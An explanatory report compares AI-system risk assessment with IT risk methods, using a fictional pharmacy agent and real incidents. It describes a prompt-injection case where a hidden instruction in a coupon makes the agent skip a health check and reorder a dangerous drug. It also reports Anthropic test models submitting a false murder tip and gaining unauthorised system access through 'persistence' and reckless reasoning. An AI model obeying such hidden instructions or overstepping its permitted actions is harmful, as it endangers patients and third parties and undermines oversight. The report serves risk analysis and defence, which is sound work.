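# Risk Assessment for AI Systems and How It Differs from IT Risk Assessment

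## What a risk assessment is, and what is being assessed

A risk assessment is a structured study of what could go wrong with a system, how likely each harm is, how bad it would be, and whether the people responsible should accept it. Aviation and nuclear engineers assess their designs this way, and IT departments assess their networks and databases. Companies that build or deploy AI systems now need risk assessments too. They have borrowed most of their methods and vocabulary from these older fields, but some of the terms change meaning when applied to AI.

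"Risk" has two common definitions. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) notes that the general management standard ISO 31000 defines it as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, which includes opportunities as well as losses. The safety standard ISO/IEC Guide 51 defines it by the probability and severity of harm. A company using the first definition can count a customer's injury as a legal cost, while one using the second has to estimate the injury itself. The second definition is a better fit for systems that deal with the public, so from here on "risk" means a possible harm together with its likelihood and severity.

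### The model and the system around it

In ordinary software, programmers write the rules. If a pharmacy's website refuses to refill an expired prescription, a line of code compares two dates, and an assessor can read it. A trained AI model contains no such line. Its developers choose a network structure and a training procedure, which adjusts the numbers inside the network until its outputs fit a large body of data well. Khlaaf (2023) writes in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* that a model's design "determines only how it learns, but not what it will learn". Even the developers have to test their model to find out how it behaves.

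The model is the trained network, and the system is the model together with its tools, data, safeguards, users and operators. Risk is a property of the whole system. The same model might suggest recipes in one product and advise on medicines in another, and an assessor who looked only at the model could not distinguish these uses. Khlaaf therefore wants every assessment to start from an operational design domain, a term from self-driving cars for the stated conditions and uses that a system was designed and assessed for. A car that is safe on a highway in clear weather may not be safe on city streets. She argues that nobody can assess a general-purpose model without a stated domain, because it has too many possible uses.

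Someone has to decide where the system ends. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018), a manual of hazard analysis, treats the boundary as the analyst's choice and recommends drawing it around the parts the designers have some control over.

Many of the systems that now need assessing are agents, which are AI systems that take actions through tools as well as producing text. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes a sharp rise in their deployment during 2025, along with growing autonomy. The survey *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) uses prompt injection to show how tools change the risks. In this attack, someone hides instructions in material the AI reads, such as a web page or an attachment. A language model receives both its operator's instructions and this material as text, and it may follow the hidden instructions. The result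 in a chatbot may be a misleading answer, but in an agent the same attack can leak data or trigger an irreversible action. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (2025), a framework for governing agents, cites research in which agents were more prone to unsafe behaviour than their underlying models, so good test results for a model do not establish that an agent built on it is safe.

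### A pharmacy's agent

This report uses the example of a fictional online pharmacy that has put an AI agent on its customer chat. All figures about the pharmacy are illustrative.

The agent handles 100,000 conversations a month. It reads the customer's messages and attached files, the customer's order record, and the pharmacy's help pages. It can answer questions, refund a past order, and reorder a medicine that the customer already receives on repeat. It is not allowed to start a new medicine or change a dose. Its instructions require it to ask, before each reorder, whether the customer's health or other medicines have changed. If the customer says yes, or if the agent cannot resolve the request, it hands the conversation to a pharmacist. Pharmacists also review a sample of completed reorders, but nobody approves an ordinary reorder before it ships.

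The wrong medicine, a missing one or bad advice can harm customers. So can a leaked order record, because a customer's medicines reveal their illnesses. The agent might serve some customers worse than others, such as those who write in a second language. A child at home could swallow tablets that should not have been sent. The pharmacy could lose money on wrongful refunds. The volume of conversations also makes rare behaviours matter. One that occurs in one conversation in 10,000 will turn up about ten times a month, but a tester who tries 500 typical conversations has only about a 5% chance of seeing it.

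A real system in Utah does much the same job. In January 2026 the company Doctronic launched a chatbot there that renews prescriptions under a temporary waiver of state law. According to Perrone (2026), in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, the chatbot confirms the patient's identity, asks about medical history, checks a national pharmacy database for a valid prescription, and then either renews it or transfers the patient to a doctor. The commentary *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) calls it an autonomous AI agent and says it covers 192 drugs. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* bars it from issuing new prescriptions, handling controlled substances or changing a treatment plan.

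In the pilot's first phase, a licensed practitioner has to authorise every request. In the second phase, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, the company will check a 10% sample. Even if the model stayed the same, the system would change a great deal, because nine in ten requests would no longer go through a doctor who might catch a bad renewal.

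The early results need careful reading for the same reason. Over five months the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, the first physician asked for more information, and a second physician usually thought the request unnecessary, so the 9% is not an error rate. The 91% doesn't measure safety either, because Doctronic's own physicians judged each case on the information the AI had gathered. If the chatbot did not obtain a crucial fact, the reviewer probably lacked it too. The sample was also small. After about three months the Utah office had received no reports of serious safety incidents. This is reassuring about the system when a practitioner approves every renewal, but it is much weaker evidence about the system without one.

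Utah has since gone further. In October 2026, the state approved an AI from the company Nolla Health that writes first-time acne prescriptions under physician oversight (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). The invented pharmacy agent has less authority, since it can only repeat what a doctor has already prescribed.

### One incident, six words

Alan Smith, the family physician who heads Utah's medical licensing board, gave Perrone an example of how a routine renewal can go wrong. A blood thinner that was right for a patient six months ago can be dangerous today if the patient has since developed a stomach ulcer.

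Suppose one of the pharmacy's customers has a repeat prescription for a blood thinner. Last month she developed an ulcer and her doctor told her to pause the medicine, but the pharmacy's record does not show this. She finds a discount coupon online, attaches the file to the chat and asks for her usual inhaler. The coupon's publisher earns a commission on every item sold and has hidden an instruction in the file for any AI that reads it to reorder all the repeat medicines on the account and skip the health question. The agent does so. When the blood thinner arrives with the inhaler, the customer assumes she should start taking it again, and a week later she is in hospital with internal bleeding.

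| Term | Meaning | In this incident |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | An outcome that the people concerned are not willing to accept | The customer bleeds internally |
| Hazard | A state of the system that can lead to a loss | The pharmacy is sending a medicine that the customer should not take at present |
| Threat | A person, event or condition that could act on the system and cause harm | The coupon's publisher |
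| Vulnerability | A weakness through which a threat can cause harm | The agent can follow commands in an attachment, and the reorder tool works without an answer to the health question |
| Failure | A component or step does not do its job | The agent does not ask the health question |
| Risk | A possible harm with its likelihood and severity | Bleeding that needs hospital care, about twice a year |

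The figure in the last row, two injuries a year, would come from an estimate of one such injury per 600,000 conversations, with 1.2 million conversations a year. The risk exists before anyone is injured, and the assessor's job is to record it then.

"Hazard" is the term people most often misuse. Leveson and Thomas define it as a state or set of conditions that, together with some worst-case environment, will lead to a loss. Their example is a nuclear plant. Its engineers cannot control the wind that carries radioactive material towards a city, but they can control the release, so the release is the hazard. Similarly, the pharmacy cannot control whether a customer swallows the tablets, but it can control whether it sends them. A hazard must also be a state that the designers want to prevent altogether. An aircraft in flight could crash, but "aircraft in flight" is not a hazard because aircraft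 are meant to fly. For the same reason, "the agent can reorder medicines" is not a hazard.

A hazard can arise without a failure. Suppose there is no coupon and the customer simply asks for all her repeat medicines. The agent asks whether anything has changed, and she says no, because her doctor has dealt with the ulcer and she thinks of it as over. The agent reorders as instructed, and the same parcel goes out, although nobody has attacked the system and no component has broken. Conversely, if the refund tool stops responding for ten minutes, it has failed but is unlikely to injure anyone.

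A failure mode is a particular way a component or step can fail. "Reorders without asking the health question" is one failure mode of the agent, and "asks only after placing the order" would be another.

Different fields use the word "threat" differently. The *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments*, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) handbook for IT systems, includes human error, equipment failure and natural disasters among the sources of threats, as well as attackers. Khlaaf uses the word only for security, where it means an undesirable event that can affect the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a system, and she adds that a threat can count as one kind of hazard. Two teams can therefore classify the same event differently and wrongly believe that they disagree about the facts.

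### Safety and security

Khlaaf defines safety as preventing a system from harming its surroundings, and security as preventing the surroundings, often an adversary, from harming the system. The coupon incident involves both. A security team would see an outsider taking control of the agent's actions, and if it counted only the damage to the pharmacy, it would find a few unwanted orders and their cost. A safety team would see a patient with the wrong medicine. The remedies also differ. A filter that strips hidden text from attachments would stop the coupon but would not protect the customer who honestly answers "no". Checking orders against her doctor's list of her current medicines would stop both parcels, if the list is up to date.

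Some engineers would not separate safety from security. Slides from INCOSE, the International Council on Systems Engineering, define safety as the absence of losses, including intentional ones, which makes security part of safety. Khlaaf separates the two because their methods are used to answer different questions, but she would still use the study of attackers in a wider safety assessment. For the pharmacy, both positions lead to nearly the same approach, which is to start from the harm and treat an attack as one way it could happen.

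The distinction can also hide the risk that other people's attacks pose to typical users. An outside team red-teamed the Doctronic system, deliberately trying to make it misbehave, and found potential vulnerabilities under adversarial use. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy concluded that the safeguards substantially limit the likelihood of harm "to typical users". That may well be right for patients who use the chatbot as intended and whom nobody else is trying to exploit. But the customer with the coupon was also a typical user, and a stranger carried out the attack.

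### Identify, analyse, evaluate

ISO 31000, *Risk management* (2018), divides a risk assessment into three steps. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (Koessler and Schuett, 2023) reviews techniques for each step.

In risk identification, the team looks for risks and their sources. With the fishbone method, for example, the team starts from a harm and keeps asking how it might occur. If the harm is a customer bleeding, the cause might be that she took a blood thinner she should have paused. She had it because the pharmacy sent it, and the pharmacy might have sent it because the agent skipped a question or got a misleading answer.

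Analysis works out the causes, consequences and likelihood of each risk. The pharmacy might count how many customers take blood thinners, test how often the agent follows instructions in hidden text, and ask several pharmacists separately how many patients would take an unexpected parcel as permission. The Delphi technique is a structured way to collect and combine such expert forecasts.

In evaluation, the team compares the result with a criterion to decide whether the risk is acceptable or needs treatment. It may use a checklist or a risk matrix, which is a grid of likelihood against severity. For example, the team can't judge whether two hospital admissions a year are acceptable until someone has set a limit.

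Risk assessment is one part of risk management, which is a wider and continuous activity. Khlaaf notes that people often conflate the two. NIST divides risk management into framing, assessing, responding to and monitoring risk. The pharmacy's managers frame the risk when they decide how much harm they will tolerate, and they respond to it when they block attachments or have a pharmacist check every reorder of a blood thinner. NIST and ISO define the scope of assessment slightly differently. NIST describes assessment as identifying, estimating and prioritising risks, and leaves the choice of action to the response. An assessment that follows NIST can therefore end in a ranked list, while one that follows ISO should also judge whether each risk is acceptable.

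NIST warns that risk assessments are often imprecise and that their validity is "bounded in time" because systems, threats and surroundings change. Assessments of AI systems can also become outdated through drift, which occurs when the inputs change after training but the model does not. Suppose a new weight-loss tablet comes on the market a year after the pharmacy's launch, and soon a fifth of all messages mention it. The training data contained nothing about the tablet or its interactions with other medicines. The pharmacy has not changed the agent, but the team has to estimate the likelihoods again because last year's estimates were based on a different mix of conversations.

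## How conventional IT risk methods work

Most IT risk assessments follow roughly the same procedure. A team lists who or what could cause harm, looks for the weaknesses that would let it happen, estimates the likelihood and the damage, and ranks the risks. NIST's guide sets this out in detail. The current edition, published in September 2012, replaced one from 2002. NIST wrote it for US federal agencies but encourages companies to use it too, and each organisation can adapt the guide's sample tables.

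Theft of the pharmacy's order records is a conventional IT risk that existed long before the AI agent. Suppose criminals try to steal the records four times a year and succeed in a quarter of their attempts.

### From threat source to rating

The team starts by listing threat sources, which NIST sorts into adversarial, accidental, structural and environmental types. It rates adversaries on capability, intent and targeting, and the other types on how widely their effects would spread. In this example, the adversary is a criminal group that wants to sell the records or blackmail customers. The list should also include accidental sources, such as an employee who emails a file of orders to the wrong address, and structural sources, such as a worn-out disk or software that runs out of memory.

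Next, the team lists threat events, which are things these sources might do. In this case, a criminal logs in with a pharmacist's stolen password and downloads the records. The team also notes how good its evidence is. NIST's scale runs from "confirmed", for events the organisation has seen itself, down to "possible", for events described by a somewhat credible source.

The team then looks for vulnerabilities. The staff login requires only a password, and any staff account can download every record at once. The team also looks for what NIST calls predisposing conditions, circumstances that make harm more or less likely once an event begins. One is that the pharmacy must hold sensitive data to do its job. If the team finds neither a vulnerability nor a predisposing condition, it gives the event a very low likelihood of causing harm and sets it aside until the next assessment.

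Likelihood combines the chance that the event begins with the chance that it then causes harm. For an attack, the team judges the first chance from the adversary's capability, intent and targeting. For accidents and breakdowns, it uses historical evidence and other data. Criminals are almost certain to attack the pharmacy within a year, which NIST rates as very high. An attack is "somewhat likely" to succeed, which is moderate. In NIST's sample table, these two ratings give a high overall likelihood.

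Impact is the size of the harm, and NIST counts harm to individuals, other organisations and the nation as well as the organisation's own losses. Its examples of harm to individuals include injury, death, psychological mistreatment and identity theft. An assessor following the guide should therefore consider the pharmacy's legal bills and also the harm to a customer whose employer learns from the stolen records that she takes an antipsychotic. Suppose the team rates the impact as moderate, which covers significant financial loss and significant harm to people that does not threaten their lives.

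The last step combines likelihood and impact. On NIST's sample grid, high likelihood and moderate impact give a moderate risk.

The result of an assessment depends partly on choices that the guide leaves open. Instead of using the sample table for likelihood, an organisation may take the larger of the two parts, the smaller, or a weighted average, as long as it states its rule. If the team had judged the impact of the theft to be high, taking the larger part would give a high risk and taking the smaller would give a moderate one. NIST also allows a team to begin from threats, from vulnerabilities, or from assets and impacts. It warns that any single starting point can cause the team to miss risks, and suggests going through the system a second time from a different one.

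A risk rating is normally no higher than the impact of one event, which can understate repeated harm. A wrongful refund of $30 would always count as trivial, even though ten thousand of them would cost $300,000. NIST solves this by defining the whole series as one event and rating the total.

### ISO/IEC 27005 and STRIDE

Companies outside the US government often work from ISO/IEC 27005, the international guidance on information security risk. It applies the ISO sequence of identifying, analysing and evaluating risks. NIST intended its own guide to be consistent with the ISO/IEC standards, so a team that knows one will recognise most of the other.

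Microsoft's STRIDE covers a much smaller part of the work. It lists six kinds of threat: spoofing (pretending to be someone else), tampering, repudiation (denying an action when nobody can prove it), information disclosure, denial of service, and elevation of privilege (gaining powers one should not have). An engineer goes through the parts of a system and asks how each threat might arise there. For example, the stolen password is spoofing, and the download is information disclosure. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman et al., 2026) groups STRIDE with other methods that break an attacker's behaviour into steps an assessor can examine. STRIDE helps a team find threat events but does not estimate how often they will happen. CVSS is also limited in scope. It scores the severity of a single software vulnerability, which is only one input to a risk.

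### FAIR: putting money on the risk

The pharmacy's managers cannot tell from a "moderate" rating how much to spend on a better login. Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR) is a method for expressing the risk in money. The Open Group, the industry consortium that maintains FAIR, defines risk in its *Standard for Risk Taxonomy (O-RT)* as the probable frequency and probable magnitude of future loss. The FAIR Institute's *Cyber Risk Scenario Taxonomy* (2025) accordingly replaces the usual question of how bad a harm would be with the question of how much the organisation stands to lose.

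With single values the calculation is short. Four attempts a year, of which a quarter succeed, make one theft a year. If each theft costs $200,000, the expected loss is

4 × 0.25 × $200,000 = $200,000 a year.

FAIR calls the 0.25 the "vulnerability", meaning the probability that an attempt leads to a loss. Most other methods use that word for the weakness itself. If the pharmacy has records of past attempts, it can estimate this probability from the share that succeeded. Otherwise it can compare the attackers' skill with the strength of its defences, both expressed as percentiles of all attackers. A login that stops the weakest 75% of all attackers will fail against a quarter of the pharmacy's attackers, provided they are a typical mix.

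The $200,000 loss per theft also has two parts. The primary loss is the direct cost, such as investigating the theft and restoring systems. Secondary losses come from other people's reactions, such as when customers leave, regulators impose fines, or lawyers file claims.

None of these inputs is known exactly, so The Open Group's *Standard for Risk Analysis (O-RA)* calls for ranges that the analyst is 90% confident contain the true value. It includes a test of that confidence in which the analyst imagines choosing between winning $1,000 if the true value falls inside the range and winning $1,000 if a wheel that is 90% black stops on black. An analyst who would rather spin the wheel is less than 90% confident and should widen the range.

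Suppose the pharmacy's analyst arrives at these ranges, with the old figures as their middle values:

| Input | Single value | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts a year | 4 | 2 to 8 |
| Share that succeed | 25% | 12.5% to 50% |
| Loss per theft | $200,000 | $50,000 to $800,000 |

A computer then runs a Monte Carlo simulation of thousands of years. For each simulated year, it draws an attempt rate and a success rate from their ranges, generates a number of thefts, draws a cost for each theft and totals them. With log-normal distributions, which have a long upper tail, the average loss is about $340,000 a year. About 37% of the years have no theft, and about 9% have losses above $1 million.

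The average is higher than $200,000 because a theft can easily cost $600,000 more than the middle value but cannot cost $600,000 less. The difference can change a decision. Suppose a second login check would halve the success rate and cost $120,000 a year. Using single values, it would save $100,000 a year, which is less than it costs, but using the ranges, it would save about $170,000. A manager might also buy it mainly to reduce the chance of a million-dollar loss in a year, which a single average does not show.

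The reliability of the result depends on the ranges. The Open Group admits that data on the size of losses have been scarce and that no method can support estimates of rare events as well as those of common ones. The calculation also assumes that the risk factors are independent. Jackson and colleagues criticise this assumption in some FAIR-style models because it ignores how one step of an attack depends on another. A skilled thief, for instance, is more likely to get in and likely to take more. If the success rate and the cost per theft had a correlation of 0.5 (on a logarithmic scale), the pharmacy's average loss would rise from $340,000 to about $410,000.

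A more serious limit for a pharmacy is that FAIR counts only the losses of the primary stakeholder, who owns or is accountable for the information. Customers are secondary stakeholders, and harm to them enters the calculation only when they react in a way that costs the company money. The Open Group also treats a breach as a loss only once someone has detected it. If a thief blackmails a customer and she never connects this with the pharmacy, her suffering adds nothing to the $200,000, though NIST's list of impacts would include it. A company that uses FAIR's arithmetic can choose to estimate the harm to customers separately.

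### The risk matrix and its faults

Many organisations rate risks with a risk matrix rather than a simulation. They place each risk on a grid, such as NIST's sample grid, by its likelihood and impact classes and read off a rating. These ratings often do not reflect an underlying numerical ranking, although *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009), a post on the blog Eight to Late, describes a widespread belief that they do.

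In this example, the pharmacy uses NIST's sample tables and counts a loss between $100,000 and $1 million as a high impact. Its ordering system breaks down about six times in five years, and each breakdown costs $120,000. Its staff accidentally expose customer records about four times in five years, and each exposure costs $900,000. Both events are almost certain to cause harm when they happen.

| | Breakdown | Exposed records |
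|---|---|---|
| Times a year | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Frequency class | Moderate (1 to 10 a year) | Low (0.1 to 1 a year) |
| Overall likelihood | High | Moderate |
| Cost each time | $120,000 | $900,000 |
| Impact class | High | High |
| Rating | **High** | **Moderate** |
| Expected loss a year | $144,000 | $720,000 |

The breakdown gets the higher rating, although exposed records cost five times as much on average. The two frequencies are close but fall in different classes, and the large difference in cost does not affect the ratings because both costs fall in the same class. NIST warns that placing a borderline risk in one class or another can significantly affect the ranking. It also suggests comparing the cumulative losses of risks that have the same or similar ratings. Comparing these two would help, but a team might not think to do it because their ratings differ.

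This is a general problem with risk matrices. Cox (2008) analyzed them mathematically in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* and found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. Very different risks can receive the same rating, and smaller risks can receive higher ratings than larger ones. The errors are worst when frequency and severity are negatively correlated, so that common events are mild and rare ones are severe. A matrix can then be "worse than useless", meaning that choosing at random would lead to better decisions. The pharmacy's two risks fit this pattern, as do many other IT risks.

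Replacing the words with scores does not solve the problem. On one of NIST's scales, an event that happens once every two years would score 2 (low), and one that happens 50 times a year would score 8 (high). The second event is a hundred times as frequent but has only four times the score. Such scores are ordinal, meaning that they rank events without measuring the differences between them, so multiplying a likelihood score by an impact score has no clear meaning. NIST does not prescribe a formula for combining them. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) argues for replacing such scales with numerical ranges and probability distributions, much as FAIR does.

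The ratings also depend on who gives them. Cox notes that two users can give opposite ratings to the same risks. Murphy and Matthews (2026), in *Making AI Risk Assessment More Objective*, argue that teams building AI systems have a motive to rate risks as manageable, since a high rating can delay a launch. They propose replacing the overall judgement with 64 checkable factors. For example, an assessor would ask whether anyone has tested for bias and how often biased decisions have happened before, instead of how likely one is. This makes a rating easier to audit, but the method still adds up scores, and the total is not a probability.

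Talbot (2018) defends the matrix, though he accepts that it can mislead, especially when the people using it are inexperienced or have an agenda. He says it keeps a workshop on track and draws decision-makers' attention to the most important risks, and he thinks the discussion it prompts is sometimes more useful than the rating. He also argues that the critics' results hold mainly within the scope of their studies, and that examining a poorly defined matrix apart from its inputs does not show how people use one in practice.

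This is a good defence of using the matrix to start a conversation. A pharmacist and a programmer who disagree about a rating may discover that they had different events in mind. The matrix is also quick, and early in a project there may be too little information for anything better. But Talbot's points do not make the ranking in the table above correct. A team could use a matrix to sort a long list into risks that need more work and risks that can wait, and then estimate frequencies and losses before deciding how to spend its money. It should be careful about what it puts aside, because a matrix is most likely to underrate risks that are rare and severe.

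### Six working assumptions

These methods calculate risk differently, but their users usually make the same six assumptions. Some of these are written into the standards, and others are habits that have worked well enough for ordinary software.

| Assumption | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Harm comes through lost confidentiality, integrity or availability | The standards |
| Something acts on a vulnerability | The standards |
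| The vulnerability can be located and fixed | Common practice |
| A test result repeats | Common practice |
| Capabilities and uses are known and stable | Common practice |
| Past frequency guides the future | The standards, with reservations |

**Conventional IT risk methods trace harm to a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability.** Someone sees information they should not see, someone or something changes it wrongly, or it is missing when people need it. NIST defines information security risks as those that arise from such losses, and The Open Group defines a loss event in the same terms. NIST's list of possible victims is broad, but an injured customer counts only if the injury follows from a problem with information or an information system.

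**Something acts on a vulnerability.** In NIST's model, a threat source initiates an event that exploits a weakness, either on purpose or by accident. In FAIR, a threat agent acts against an asset. This assumption requires an event and something for the event to act on, but not an attacker, because the agent can be a storm or a technician who makes a mistake.

A security team typically expects to trace a vulnerability to a line of code, a setting or a missing check, and then correct it. However, NIST's highest class of vulnerability includes those for which nobody can identify a remedy, and NIST also recognises weaknesses that an organisation cannot easily correct, such as dependence on outdated technology.

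**Testers expect results to repeat.** After developers repair the pharmacy's login, a tester tries the stolen password again. If the password no longer works, the team considers the problem solved, because the same input should give the same result tomorrow. NIST also asks for "repeatability", but it means that a later team can carry out the assessment in a comparable way, not that the system will behave the same way twice.

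**Capabilities and uses are known and stable.** An assessor normally begins by describing what the system does and who uses it, then relies on that description until the next review. Assessors do this only for convenience, and NIST tells organisations to decide in advance how long they can use an assessment's results.

**Analysts use past frequency to estimate future likelihood.** NIST bases the likelihood of accidents and breakdowns on historical evidence, and The Open Group suggests estimating the frequency of losses directly from recent events where possible. But The Open Group tells analysts to estimate the underlying factors instead if there are no past losses or if the controls have changed. NIST lists the limited resemblance between past and future as a source of uncertainty, and it describes how attackers respond to new defences by changing their timing, targets or methods. If the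 pharmacy adds a second login check, its record of four attempts a year and one success may be a poor guide to future thefts, because it dates from before the check.

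## Which assumptions fail for AI systems

In January 2023 NIST published the *AI Risk Management Framework*, a voluntary framework separate from its older guide for IT systems. It describes the risks of AI as "in many ways unique", and its Appendix B lists how they differ from the risks of traditional software. Training data may not represent the people who will use a system, and it can become outdated. Developers find it hard to predict how large pre-trained models will fail, to reproduce their results, or to decide what to test. According to the appendix, earlier frameworks cannot adequately manage harmful bias or deal with the risks of generative AI.

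NIST lists risks that are "new or increased" but does not say which are new and which are increased. An assessor has to separate them, because an increased risk may only need more of the usual work, while a new one may need a different method. An AI failure is not new merely because no part broke, since ordinary software does not wear out either. Software fails because of mistakes in its design, and it fails every time the same conditions arise.

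### Harm without a breach

Suppose that 30,000 of the pharmacy's monthly conversations are reorders, 27,000 in English and 3,000 in Spanish. In 5% of each group, the customer mentions a change in health, which should send the conversation to a pharmacist. The agent misses 2% of these warnings in English and 10% in Spanish, or 27 a month in English and 15 in Spanish. Spanish conversations are a tenth of the reorders but contain more than a third of the missed warnings. The overall miss rate of 2.8% does not show this difference. Nobody has stolen or altered any data, and the service has been available all month.

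Each of these reorders leaves the pharmacy with an accurate record of what the customer asked for and what the agent did, and nobody has wrongly changed any information. A security specialist might still call it a loss of integrity, since the pharmacy now holds an order that should not exist. But if every bad decision counts as a loss of integrity, the category no longer helps a team identify risks.

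A stronger reply is that security assessments were never meant to cover discrimination or poor care, which lawyers and quality managers handle. That is fair as long as they take part. If the pharmacy gives the whole job to its security team, which considers only confidentiality, integrity and availability, the assessment will leave out the 15 Spanish-speaking customers.

The assumption therefore fails for AI systems, but it already failed for ordinary software. A website with an English-only health form would harm the same customers without any breach. The gap is harder to see in an AI system, because anyone can notice that a form has no Spanish version, but the difference between 2% and 10% appears only when someone measures each group separately. In principle, the team can fix this simply by adding these losses to its list and measuring them.

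### An incident with no attacker

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic was testing its model Claude Haiku 4.5 by having it generate example tasks on randomly selected web pages and then perform them. One page was PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the Philadelphia police collect tips about open homicide cases. The model filled in the form and submitted it, though it had no information to report. According to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), the message included the words "I may have information regarding this case".

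The police learned of the tip on 7 October, 81 days later, when Anthropic told them. They found it in the website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded to investigators, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups this kind of case with others in which a model submitted a sensitive form "when it should not have", and describes the real-world impact of all the cases in the report as minimal. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic's tests also sent 20 visa applications through a US State Department website, one in May and 19 in August.

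Nobody attacked anything in Philadelphia. Even so, an assessor who followed NIST's guide for IT systems could have listed a good deal before the test began:

| Step in NIST's guide | Possible entry |
|---|---|
| Threat source | The test agent, as an accidental source |
| Threat event | The agent submits a form on a live website that belongs to someone else |
| Vulnerability | No technical block on submitting forms |
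| Predisposing condition | The test picks pages at random, and some of them lead to police, courts or hospitals |
| Impact | Wasted police time, a false lead, distress to a victim's family |
| Likelihood | No basis for an estimate |

The first row stretches NIST's category of accidental sources, which covers people. But an agent that fills in a form correctly with invented content resembles a careless employee more than a worn-out disk. If the assessor accepts that classification, most of the other entries follow, and they lead to an ordinary remedy, which is to stop the test agent from submitting anything to a live site.

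The last row is harder to fill in, because the agent had no hostile intent to rate and the assessor would have had no record of similar accidents. The table also relies on hindsight. NIST's sample list of events without an adversary includes mishandled information, incorrect privilege settings, disk errors and floods, so an assessor using it would be unlikely to think of a false murder tip.

Conventional test scripts have also bothered strangers, for example by emailing real customers, but an engineer wrote those actions and could have read them beforehand. In the Philadelphia case, the model produced both the task and the text. Anthropic attributes most of the cases in its report to "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction when it cannot complete a task as given. The false tip may have a simpler explanation, since the model had been told to perform tasks on web pages and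 that page was for sending tips.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four more serious incidents, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models were told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration, which any IT auditor would recognise as a fault, had connected them to the open internet. Checking the network settings could have prevented all four incidents. The models' conduct once they were online was a less familiar cause. Anthropic calls it "biased reasoning", meaning a selective reading of the evidence that favours carrying on, and "recklessness", according to Security Affairs' *A New Claude's Sandbox Failure Shows How AI Can Rationalize Real-World Harm*.

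IT risk assessment assumes that something acts on a vulnerability. This assumption still holds formally for AI systems, because an assessor can enter the agent as the thing that acts. But the standard lists of threat sources do not include a type that has an employee's access, works at a computer's speed, and chooses actions that nobody specified.

### Advice with no faulty line

A customer who takes a blood thinner asks a pharmacy's AI agent whether she can use ibuprofen for a sore knee. The agent replies that a few days should be fine, which is dangerous advice because the combination raises the risk of bleeding. If that sentence were on a help page, a pharmacist would find it and delete it. The model has no stored sentence to delete, and the parameters that produced this answer also produce its good ones.

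The developers can train the model further on correct answers about ibuprofen. That may fix the answer to this customer's wording, but the agent may still answer wrongly when someone uses a brand name or misspells the drug. The training may also make the agent too cautious about harmless drug combinations. The pharmacy can also instruct the agent never to recommend painkillers to people on blood thinners, and the agent will usually follow that instruction.

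Security teams have long experience with flaws they cannot remove. When a hospital scanner runs on software that its maker no longer updates, they cut the scanner off from the internet. The pharmacy could similarly put a conventional check around the model. Before any reply about medicines goes out, a program could look up the customer's prescriptions in a database of interactions and block the reply if it finds a match. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a similar measure that Anthropic took after its incidents, a classifier that watches for attempts to escape a test environment, blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a human.

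This works better for actions than for advice. A reorder has a customer number, a product and a quantity, and a few lines of code can check all three. Advice is free text, so the program must work out which medicines the reply concerns and whether it recommends them. In practice a second model would probably do that, and it would miss some cases for reasons just as hard to locate. The assumption that a team can find and fix the flaw therefore fails for the model but still largely holds for the system around it.

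### The same message, a different answer

A language model calculates a probability for each possible next word or word fragment, and most products then choose at random among the likely ones. The same message can therefore get different answers. If the agent skips the health question in 2% of cases, a tester who sends one reorder request will most likely see it behave correctly. Developers can switch off the random choice, but small rounding differences between runs on shared hardware can still change an answer.

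Security Affairs reports that when researchers recreated the scenarios from Anthropic's incidents, the models took severely harmful actions in 82% of runs. An investigator who replayed a scenario only once might have seen a run without such an action and concluded that the problem was gone.

Conventional software can also fail intermittently. Some bugs appear only when two processes reach the same data in the wrong order, and a test can pass a thousand times before it fails. Programmers deal with such bugs by repeating the test and tracking how often it fails. Testers can do the same with a model, because its failure rate is much more stable than a single answer, provided that the model and the mix of inputs stay the same. They can use statistics to work out how many repetitions they need.

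Even if the agent always gave identical answers to identical messages, a tester could not assume that a result for one message holds for others. The tester who tried one stolen password on the pharmacy's repaired login could conclude that other stolen passwords would fail too, because the code handles them all alike. The agent's answers follow no such rule. It may ask the health question when a customer writes "please reorder my tablets" and skip it when she writes "same again, quick, I'm at the airport". The tester therefore has to argue separately that other messages are similar enough to the one tested. This problem is deeper than randomness and close to new, whereas randomness is an old problem on a larger scale.

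### An update that removes a safeguard

Suppose the pharmacy rents its model from an AI company, which replaces it with a better version. The old model could not read handwriting, so the agent passed photographs of doctors' notes to a pharmacist. The new model reads them well, and the agent starts handling them itself. A customer who takes a blood thinner sends a photograph of a note stating that her ulcer has healed. The note is two years old and concerns an earlier ulcer. A pharmacist would probably have noticed the date, but the agent accepts the note and reorders the medicine.

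The agent's inability to read handwriting had been an unlisted safeguard, and the improvement removed it even though nobody at the pharmacy had changed anything.

IT departments handle this through change management. The pharmacy should stay on a fixed version of the model, treat any replacement as a change to the system, and repeat the assessment before it switches. The assumption of stability then largely holds, at least until the AI company withdraws the old version.

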